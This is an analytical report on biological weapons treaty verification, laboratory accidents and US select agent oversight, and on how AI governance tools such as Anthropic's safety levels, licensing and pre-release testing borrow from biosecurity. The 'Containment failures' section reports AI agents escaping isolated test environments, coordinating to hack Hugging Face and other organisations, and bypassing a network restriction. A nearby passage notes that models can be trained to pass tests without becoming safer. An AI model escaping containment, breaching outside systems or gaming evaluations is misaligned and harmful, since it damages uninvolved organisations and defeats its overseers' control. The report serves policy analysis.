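The BWC has no inspectors and no body that rules on compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, while three Council members voted against and ten abstained. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack with biological weapons, but not a suspected programme to develop them.

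The treaty's secretariat is a small unit in Geneva. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), names five of the unit's officials and an intern who served that meeting. Around 2020 the treaty cost its members about $1.4 million a year, and they have since added one post. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff. The comparison is slightly unfair because that organisation also had to supervise the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, but five officials could not inspect the world's laboratories whatever the rules were.

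Instead of inspections, members have the confidence-building measures they agreed on in 1986, which are annual reports on their own relevant laboratories and activities. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), 106 members sent a report in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 9 December 2025, 117 had sent one that year, which was about 62% of the membership and the sixth annual record in a row.

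The rising number is good news, but it measures only whether governments file something. Members may send only the forms they have information for, so some of the 117 reports may be incomplete. Members broadly agree that the reports are not detailed enough to judge compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that outsiders cannot see many of the reports and that their accuracy is in doubt. The main benefit may be domestic, since a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing before it can fill in the forms.

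The Soviet Union filed reports from 1987 while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official keepers, along with the United States and Britain. In about 1973, a year after signing, its leaders secretly approved a large expansion of their existing biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat was an effective disguise because vaccine work uses much of the same equipment and many of the same skills.

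The disguise nearly failed in April 1979, when people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. This was plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock and people can catch it by eating contaminated meat. The security police took away hospital records. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked for an explanation, but the treaty gave them no right to visit.

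In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to scientists in the United States. Several listeners found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax. In May 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city that year. The team interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it,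 rather than along one line downwind of the laboratory.

The team published its results in 1994 and counted at least 66 deaths. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the toll at seventy. An exact count is unlikely because of the missing hospital records. The paper also describes an earlier concealed outbreak, in which smallpox from a Soviet weapons site killed three people near Aralsk in 1971. That outbreak predates the treaty, so of the two, only Sverdlovsk is evidence of a violation.

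Outsiders learned about the rest of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials then pressed for access, and in January 1991 they visited four Biopreparat sites, where they found suspicious equipment and got evasive answers. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let the two countries visit more sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories.

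Nobody outside Russia can therefore confirm that all the work stopped. Patrick and Barton report that the US government believes both Russia and North Korea have secret offensive programmes today. This is an intelligence judgement, and the public cannot check most of the evidence for it.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq is the best test of whether inspectors could have done better. It signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, so it was not yet a full member when it ran its earlier weapons programme. The ceasefire terms gave UN inspectors powers far beyond anything in the treaty. They could demand documents, take samples and enter sites without the owner's agreement.

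Iraq told inspectors it had done only a little defensive research. It presented its main production site, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory, and inspectors who visited in 1991 could not prove otherwise. The most useful evidence came from trade records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed for diagnosis.

In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of the Al Hakam plant in 1996.

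The inspections succeeded, and the trade evidence had begun to produce results before the defection. But they took four years in a defeated country under severe sanctions, and no ordinary treaty member would accept such treatment.

A verification system has to avoid false accusations as well as missed programmes. In 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq still had a biological weapons programme, but search teams found no such weapons after the invasion. Iraq's earlier lies had made its later denials hard to believe, and inspectors could not prove that the programme did not exist.

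### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol (an additional legal agreement) to add verification to the treaty. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities, created an organisation to visit some of them at random, and allowed members to request an investigation of a suspicious site.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks stopped because the negotiators needed consensus. CBW Events points out that the other members could have continued without that rule. Any protocol they agreed on would not have covered the United States and its large biotechnology industry.

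The American objection has some force. Suppose governments declared 1,000 sites and inspectors visited 50 at random each year. Each site would have a 5% chance of a visit in a given year and about a 40% chance of at least one visit over ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Undeclared sites would never be selected, and even a visit may prove little, as the inspections at Al Hakam showed.

Supporters could reply that verification doesn't need to catch every cheat to be useful. A government that feared visits could not have used a large declared network like Biopreparat as easily. It would have had to move the weapons work to smaller hidden sites, or prepare a cover story for every building and train the staff to repeat it. This reply is persuasive for a programme with tens of thousands of employees, but much weaker for one with thirty, which modern biology makes more feasible.

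### The case for the treaty

The BWC appears to have had some value despite the Soviet case. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) accepts that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification, but argues that it has played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading in the way many people feared. There has been no confirmed case of a state using biological weapons on a battlefield since 1975.

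Even governments that violated the BWC have acted as if the norm against biological weapons mattered. Any member can withdraw with three months' notice, but the Soviet Union stayed in and lied about its weapons program for almost twenty years. No government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons and most of them say so. But secrecy also has military advantages, so concealment doesn't prove that a government feels bound by the norm.

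Other explanations for the small number of programmes are also plausible. Many strategists consider biological weapons of little military use, because disease acts slowly, is hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side. Nixon called their consequences "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" when he renounced them in 1969, three years before the treaty. The BWC therefore did not cause the United States to disarm, although it made Nixon's decision harder for later presidents to reverse.

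The treaty's effect on national law is easier to show. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within its territory, and CBW Events (2025) notes that a treaty without effective implementation is essentially "just a declaration of intent". Britain passed a law to implement the treaty in 1974, and the United States did so in 1990. Since 2001, American law has also made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification, a test very close to the treaty's own. These laws let police act against a person who is still preparing an attack.

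How many weapons programmes the BWC has prevented is unknowable on present evidence. Researchers would need to know how many governments considered a programme and why they decided against it, and those decisions are mostly secret. Even the number of existing programmes is uncertain:

known programmes = existing programmes × share that outsiders discover

Two known secret programmes would suggest a total of about four if outsiders discover half of all such programmes, or about twenty if they discover a tenth. The Soviet programme grew for about sixteen years before a senior insider defected, which is a reason not to assume that outsiders discover a high share.

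### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Verification did not return to the formal agenda for 21 years. In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. Besides verification, the group has discussed creating one body to advise members on scientific developments and another to help poorer countries with peaceful uses of biology.

The second body matters politically because Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries believe export controls and sanctions break that promise, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. This dispute is decades old, and many governments will not accept stronger checks without more help in return.

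Progress was slow in 2025. The annual meeting of members, which oversees the treaty's budget and its work between major conferences (UNIDIR, 2026), opened and closed on the same day in December. Russia alone stopped the discussion by raising the same procedural objections as in the two previous years. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia.

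The working group has done better in 2026. Members had agreed on about half of its draft report by the end of the December 2025 session. The share, including passages they had accepted only informally, reached 75% in February and 93.5% in August. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 would then have to adopt the results.

The percentages make agreement look closer than it is. The chair warned in February that what remained "may be the most difficult parts", and members may abandon every agreed passage if they cannot agree on the whole package. In August they still disagreed about sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting and when decisions should require consensus. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections to the whole package, but the United States has also held up particular passages, including one on accepting money from non-member donors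 such as the European Union.

Even if members agreed on the whole draft in December, it would not create inspections. It would set up another working group on compliance and verification, which would meet for 20 days a year. In February the United States wanted this group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many other members wanted it to cover more of the treaty. Members also disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. By the end of the August session they had settled most of the wording on what the group may discuss, but not the substance. CBW Events estimates that a new organisation would be at least a decade away even if formal negotiations began at once.

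The first reforms would cost two to three times the current budget. Three times the older budget figure of $1.4 million is about $4.2 million, less than a sixth of what the United States spent on FSAP in 2016. These sums are tiny by government standards, but many foreign ministries have instructions not to increase spending on international bodies.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would help enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". American officials held an event about the proposal in Geneva that December. A senior State Department official attended, which suggests the government was serious, but much of the proposal was still unresolved.

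CBW Events raises two problems with a shared system. Governments might have to train it on classified information, which could then leak, and members may not trust an accusation if nobody can explain how the software reached it.

The history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes suggests that such a system could find leads but could not replace investigators. Software could compare many countries' trade records and flag an import like Iraq's growth material much faster than people did. It could also search satellite pictures and scientific papers for signs of undeclared work. But the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak became clear only after investigators had autopsy evidence and could interview families, and software cannot analyse records that a government withholds. AI would therefore be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, although the BWC currently has none.

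False alarms would also be a serious problem. A false accusation against a government could start a diplomatic crisis, whereas a DNA supplier can resolve a false alarm by calling the customer. Developers could test the system on old trade and satellite data from Iraq and on similar data from countries without programmes, but with so few confirmed programmes, they would still find it hard to estimate how often the system was wrong.

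### Smallpox, safety guidance and Resolution 1540

The two smallpox repositories, at CDC in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state centre in Siberia, do undergo international inspection. World Health Organization (WHO) teams inspect both sites about every two years and publish reports on the sites' safety and security. A WHO committee must also approve research with the live virus.

This arrangement works because it is narrow. Inspectors know which two sites to visit, both governments consent, and no company makes money from the virus. But it covers only declared stocks, so WHO inspectors had no way of finding the forgotten vials on the NIH campus. According to Alibek, the Soviet Union produced smallpox for weapons while it was an official guardian of the virus.

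For other pathogens, WHO offers advice. In its laboratory biosafety manual, revised in 2020, it recommends that laboratories match their precautions to the risks of each procedure. It published new guidance on laboratory biosecurity in 2024. Countries can copy these documents into their own laws, which helps governments with few experts, but WHO cannot penalise countries that ignore them.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member, including those outside the BWC. Governments must not help terrorists or other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against these groups obtaining such weapons, secure dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports.

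The resolution extended a duty like the BWC's Article IV to almost the whole world without years of negotiation. But it requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and the committee that follows up on it relies mainly on governments' own reports. The committee can offer help to countries with weak laws, but it cannot inspect laboratories or impose fines. The resolution is also aimed at deliberate misuse, so a country could comply fully and still have unsafe laboratories.

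### Escapes outside the United States

Accidents abroad show how much an international safety rule would have to cover.

| Place and date | Probable cause | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union, 1977 | Influenza virus from a laboratory or vaccine trial; never confirmed | Worldwide epidemic, mainly among young people |
| Singapore, September 2003 | SARS virus had contaminated another virus culture | One infection |
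| Taiwan, December 2003 | Researcher cleaned up a spill without proper protection | One infection |
| Beijing, spring 2004 | Staff used SARS virus that they had not fully inactivated | Nine cases, one death |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus escaped through damaged drains | Outbreak on eight farms |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Vaccine factory used expired disinfectant on its waste gas | More than 10,000 positive tests for *Brucella* |

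Several of the causes also appeared at CDC. The Singapore infection began with a contaminated culture, as did CDC's 2014 influenza accident, and the Beijing cases began with failed inactivation, as did CDC's anthrax accident. Inspectors at CDC also found expired disinfectant. An international body could therefore require a few basic precautions that would make sense almost everywhere, such as proof that an inactivation method works and regular checks on waste treatment.

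The first Beijing researcher fell ill with SARS in late March 2004, but officials did not announce the outbreak until about four weeks later. The International Health Regulations, which have bound nearly every country since 2007, now require governments to notify WHO of any SARS case within 24 hours of assessing it, whatever its source, but that rule would not have helped while doctors failed to recognise the disease. Requiring laboratories to monitor their staff's health, and to tell hospitals which viruses they worked with, might have saved several weeks.

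A rule written for research laboratories could have missed the Lanzhou leak, because its source was a factory making animal vaccines. *Brucella* bacteria drifted from the factory in July and August 2019, and people at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive that November. Local officials had confirmed 3,245 infections by September 2020, and the count later passed 10,000. Brucellosis rarely spreads between people, so foreign governments had little reason to demand access, but they had an interest in learning the cause because other countries also make *Brucella* vaccine.

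Air crash investigation is a more realistic model for biosecurity rules than weapons inspection. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must investigate, and it is expected to publish the cause so that others can learn from it. A similar duty for laboratory escapes would need only a small secretariat. It would be harder to enforce than the aviation rules, because a country can ban unsafe airlines from landing but cannot easily keep out a virus. Research funders and scientific journals could apply some pressure by refusing to work with laboratories that concealed accidents.

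National governments can change how they oversee laboratories after an escape, as Britain did with Pirbright. The agriculture department had licensed and inspected the site while also paying for much of the research there. After the outbreak, the government moved inspections to the independent health and safety agency. No international body had the power to order this change.

Chris Baraniuk's *BMJ* feature on laboratory leaks followed a possible death from plague in Russia. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the feature found that leaks have historically been "not uncommon". The cases in the table are numerous enough to support that claim, but the Russian death was only a suspected case and should not count as another leak without further evidence.

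## What AI governance has borrowed from biosecurity

Four tools for governing AI resemble biosecurity tools that the United States uses domestically. The evidence that the AI tools were copied from biosecurity is much stronger for two of the four.

| AI tool | Biological counterpart | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Levels | Biosafety levels | Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named the source |
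| Licences for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models | FSAP | Researchers writing about AI licences cited FSAP as a precedent |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Review of dual-use research | Resemblance only; Anthropic's testing rules do not mention research review |
| Vetting of users who want fewer restrictions | Synthesis screening | Resemblance only |

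### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and described them as "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards". A model's level depends on the harm it could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own, and each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Models it covered in 2023 |
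|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons information too unreliable to use; Anthropic put Claude 2 here |
| ASL-3 | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or a limited ability to act autonomously |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined; Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model |

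Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) keep the graded structure of the biosafety levels and one of their weaknesses, which is that the organisation that wants to do the work decides how dangerous it is. Anthropic acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs are for systems that nobody has built. It would therefore have to start following parts of its policy before it could write the rest, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

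The name "AI Safety Level" (ASL), modeled on biosafety levels, is slightly misleading. Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents, but Anthropic's containment measures for ASL-3 were mostly protections against theft, which makes them closer to biosecurity. In 2023 the company thought even simple measures would probably stop an ASL-3 model from stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

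Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) had no legal force. The biosafety manual is often voluntary too, but some funding agencies require it, and Federal Select Agent Program inspectors use checklists based on it. Anthropic wrote the ASLs for itself and made a staff member responsible for implementing them, with quarterly reports to the board and to a trust that helps oversee the company. It planned to share information about incidents with other AI developers where security and the law allowed. Nobody could fine Anthropic for a violation, but its strongest commitment was to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, which could cost a company far more than most fines.

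Self-inspection did find some problems. Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year in its log of policy updates. Staff finished one set of tests three days late and changed another set without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so staff would not have to rush. The reason is sensible, and the company deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but a registered laboratory cannot extend a deadline after missing it.

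### The case for licensing AI developers

Most licences cover the sale or use of a finished product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, cited FSAP as an unusual example of a rule that also covers research and development. This is attractive for AI because someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer released it.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya examined the precedent in December 2023 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They reviewed audits and earlier research and interviewed three former CDC officials with long experience of FSAP. One had since taken a senior post at a laboratory that FSAP inspects. Two of the officials checked the finished study for accuracy.

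The study concludes that FSAP and its Canadian equivalent offer "a good precedent for an AI licensing regime". All three officials thought registration worked. One former inspector said some applicants never got approval, and another said every maximum-containment laboratory she knew to have serious problems had been shut down. The official who now worked at a laboratory agreed that registration was necessary, but one of her researchers faced a wait of about a year to be registered.

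The study's best data are on experiments that need separate approval. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests from laboratories that thought they might be planning one. Twenty met the definition, and CDC refused eight of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control. That 40% refusal rate is good evidence that approval was not automatic. But the evidence covers very little of the work, since only nine registered entities (3%) had proposed or conducted such experiments.

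The study's other main number is weaker evidence. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the ten or so registrations that FSAP had suspended or revoked by 2016 a reasonably high proportion, but it could equally mean that FSAP rarely used its powers. The interviews have a similar limitation, because former inspectors are well informed about the programme but likely to view it favourably.

The study found contradictory evidence on the burden of compliance. More than 20% of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. One former inspector thought most researchers avoided select agents because of the rules.

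The proposed AI licence would keep FSAP's most important features. A developer would need permission to build the riskiest models, would have to meet safety standards, and could lose the licence for failing to meet them. Developers of less capable models would be exempt, much as FSAP exempts laboratories that handle only common microbes. The study's lessons for AI cover licences, inspectors and checklists but include little about accident reports, through which FSAP learns of most failures between inspections.

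### Inspectors and checklists

FSAP does not contract out its inspections. Most of its inspectors had relevant advanced degrees, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya took as evidence that a government can employ people able to check advanced technical work. But one of their interviewees said that some inspectors came "straight out of university" and started work after five days of instruction. Another said that scientists who joined CDC became administrators and lost touch with practical research.

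The study therefore recommends that outside experts advise inspectors and verify their findings without replacing them. Britain's inspectors can already consult expert committees. In 2015 the US health department also suggested considering independent tests of select agent material. According to the study, Dugway ignored an internal test showing that too much anthrax remained, and it might have taken an outsider's result more seriously. An AI regulator might find it harder to recruit good inspectors because AI companies pay so much more than governments.

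The advice on checklists is more mixed. A checklist suits a known hazard with known precautions, because it tells everyone what to do and helps even experts remember every step. It works badly for a new danger. All three former officials agreed that FSAP deals poorly with engineered pathogens, whose risks experts may disagree about.

An AI developer could also train a model to pass a published test without making it any safer. The study recommends keeping such tests secret from developers, changing them often, and always combining them with an assessment of the particular model. Laboratories can similarly clean up before an announced inspection.

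But an assessment is only useful if someone can make a reasonable prediction. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that regulating pathogens by predicting their danger from their genetic sequences would be impossible for decades. It also warned that anyone who could predict dangerous features could use the same knowledge to design them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expected AI capabilities to be similarly hard to predict. They suggested combining assessments with checklists and several independent layers of protection, and slowing down or pausing where the evidence was too poor.

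The study acknowledges that some of its lessons do not rest on evidence from the Federal Select Agent Program. The case for checklists, for example, comes partly from research on surgery. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a government can license dangerous research than that any particular design would work for AI.

Nearly three years later, the United States still does not require a licence to train frontier models. Developers have moved towards the study's advice on assessment, but Anthropic has retreated from the pause that was supposed to make up for poor predictions. By February 2026 it was also finding prediction harder. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

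### Testing a model before release

Like dual-use research review, Anthropic's original testing protocol put an assessment before the dangerous step. But Anthropic carried out every stage itself, whereas research review also involves the scientist's university and funder.

The protocol required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the point that worried it, so a model that passed one test could grow fourfold before the next without reaching that point. If a test gave a warning, staff had to pause training until they had either put the next level's containment measures in place or shown that the test was too cautious.

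This was more precise than the American rules on pathogen research, which used phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" without defining them. But in October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not good enough to support it, and replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Careful people can disagree about such an argument, as they could about the pathogen rules.

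A review just before release also comes later than a funding review. By then the model exists, somebody could steal it, and staff may already be using it. In this respect the review is closer to the argument over publishing the bird flu papers, which began after the scientists had made the virus. Anthropic's tests during training partly solve this problem.

Research review had few penalties for most of its history, so AI developers lost little by not copying them. The lack of a separate funder matters more. NIH had conflicts of interest, but it could refuse to pay for an experiment a university wanted to do. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, and both work for the company that wants to release the model.

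### Checking the customer

Like a DNA supplier, Anthropic cannot tell from a request alone whether the person behind it is a vaccine developer or an attacker.

Anthropic's first policy allowed for a small group of vetted researchers to use potentially harmful biological capabilities, for example in cancer research, if their organisations had strong security. In October 2024, it published plans to judge such partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. For everyone else, automated classifiers would examine requests and answers in real time, and slower checks would look for anything the classifiers missed.

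| | Synthesis screening | Anthropic's planned checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | Comparison with sequences of concern | Classifiers that look for harmful requests and answers |
| Check on the customer | Every customer, with more questions after a match | Detailed vetting for partners who need adjusted safeguards |
| Minimum time to keep records | Eight years | 30 days for ASL-3 models, under the 2023 policy |
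| Reports to the authorities | FBI contact for suspicious orders | Cooperation with the authorities in the most serious cases |

A DNA supplier can check several years of order records if a customer comes under suspicion, but an AI developer that kept conversations for only 30 days could not look back that far. Privacy is a good reason for the shorter period, since people tell AI models far more about themselves than they put in a DNA order.

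Synthesis screening was voluntary for many years, so Anthropic did not drop any legal requirement when it adopted similar checks. But the November 2026 DNA policy adds government tests of suppliers and penalties for institutions that break the rules, and Anthropic's plans had no equivalent of either.

A user refused by one AI developer may also be able to turn to another, as a refused DNA buyer can turn to another supplier. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to share information about weaknesses and incidents with other developers. This could help them fix the same weaknesses, but it would not necessarily identify the users who had exploited them.

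### Promises and laws in 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. DNA suppliers similarly complain about competitors that win orders by not screening. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it now considers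 listing specific controls for future levels "overly rigid" and has stopped doing so. The levels therefore resemble biosafety levels much less than they did, since biosafety levels specify in advance the equipment and procedures a laboratory will need.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were at first worried by the loss of the pledge but came to a more favourable view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive precautions. Scientists have a similar reason not to flag their own projects for review. The blogger thezvi was more critical, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many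 people had based important decisions.

Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals in place of the pledge, along with a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April the company's oversight trust has also been able to ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but not whether the results were safe. Some of GAO's experts criticized FSAP inspections for much the same limitation.

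Anthropic can also change its rules quickly. It had revised the new policy four times by July, when it released version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By contrast, the latest revision of the select agent list took a year to go from proposal to rule. Speed is useful in a field that changes this fast, but the company can use it to loosen its rules as well as to improve them.

According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which have also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million, the amount Texas A&M paid in 2008. New York requires developers to register from November 2026, and its main rules take effect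 in January 2027, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. Officials can learn from a register who is doing the work, but an FSAP certificate also gives permission to do it, which officials can withdraw.

Illinois's audit law gives outside checks a legal basis that Anthropic's policy cannot. The law's value will depend partly on whether auditors can examine the work as well as the paperwork, and on what happens when they find a problem.

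President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". An outside auditor adds a check beyond self-assessment, but inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) can arrive unannounced, and the programme can stop a laboratory's work.

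### Containment failures in the summer of 2026

Developers test a model's hacking skills in environments meant to be isolated from real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models had got out of these environments and broken into real organisations' computer systems.

In OpenAI's case, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured.

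These failures resemble the laboratory accidents of 2014 and 2015 in that people relied on containment they had not checked well enough. CDC scientists moved anthrax to a lower containment level because they believed it was dead, and the AI developers ran dangerous tests because they believed the models could not reach real targets. Reliably checking those beliefs would have done more good than carefully following the rules that depended on them.

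Disclosure was also slow in some cases. At least three months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's tests, in April, and the announcement. The contaminated flu culture at CDC also went unnoticed for months, and the agency's leaders heard about it only weeks after it was discovered. Anthropic's delay may have been mostly a failure to notice, as CDC's was at first, but the dates alone don't show how long the company knew. Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Similarly, the poultry laboratory in Georgia, rather than CDC itself, discovered CDC's mistake.

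OpenAI reported a later incident faster. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI had published an account by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. CDC also reported its Ebola accident much faster than its earlier ones, though containment had failed again at both organisations.

The comparison is limited because AI agents, unlike anthrax spores, can look for a way out of containment. The agents in July exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and many worked together on the attack. An AI developer therefore has to test containment against something that may search for weaknesses and try again after a failure. But computer records can make an investigation easier. METR could count the agents' messages, while CDC's investigators had to rely partly on people's memories.

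The harm was different too. The AI systems broke into organisations that had no part in the tests, while none of the five federal laboratory accidents caused a known infection.

FSAP's rules also required laboratories to report a release immediately, even if nobody fell ill. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

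## Whether a weak record in biology counts against a template for AI

A tool's poor record is a reason to be wary of copying it, but how wary depends on why the tool did poorly. The record in biology can support at least four different conclusions about AI.

### Four answers

The most pessimistic conclusion is that a government that struggles to oversee biology should expect to do worse with AI, because biological hazards change more slowly and are better understood. FSAP oversees a list of 68 agents and toxins at 230 registered entities, and it can enter a laboratory without notice or shut it down. Even so, it had learned of only 10 of at least 21 failed inactivations between 2003 and 2015, and the latest revision of its list took a year. An AI regulator would have to oversee models whose abilities change within months and often surprise their own developers. Critics of using nuclear governance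 as a template for AI make similar arguments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found frequent objections that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that AI develops faster than institutions can respond.

A more favourable reading compares FSAP with what it replaced. Before it existed, the United States had no national rules on who could use these agents, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that a world without it would probably be less safe. Famous accidents also give a biased picture, because investigators write long reports about failures but not about weeks when nothing goes wrong. Registered laboratories have reported no thefts since 2003, and FSAP knows of no illness among the general public from the work it regulates. It is therefore more sensible to compare FSAP with no oversight than with perfect oversight,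 and an AI licence that did as well would be worth having.

Others think the basic tools are sound but that governments built them badly. FSAP covers a short list of agents because Congress wrote the law that way, NIH's rules apply only where NIH provides funding, and CDC owns some of the laboratories that its own programme regulates. None of this is inherent in licensing or inspection. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models trained on pathogen data, and proposes rules to avoid three faults of American biosafety policy. The rules would leave little room for local judgement, so that similar cases get similar treatment. Institutions would not regulate themselves from beginning to end, and laboratories without government funding would face the same rules as those with it.

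Gillum's proposal in *Issues in Science and Technology* is broader. He wants one national agency to set shared definitions and follow projects from the first plan to publication, because an experiment can become more dangerous after the committee has approved it.

The Federation of American Scientists also blames the design, but doubts that repairing one tool at a time will work. It describes a "whoops then fix" cycle, in which the government waits for something to go wrong, reaches for the nearest solution and gives the job to whichever agency is most convenient. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on DNA screening and ten to modernise its rules on dual-use research. The federation therefore lists seven requirements for a new institution, including the power to create new tools, test them before full use and keep revising them, as programmers do with software. It argues persuasively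 that the current system is slow, but offers little evidence that a new institution would fix this. Its estimate that such an agency would have introduced DNA screening within 18 months is an untested guess.

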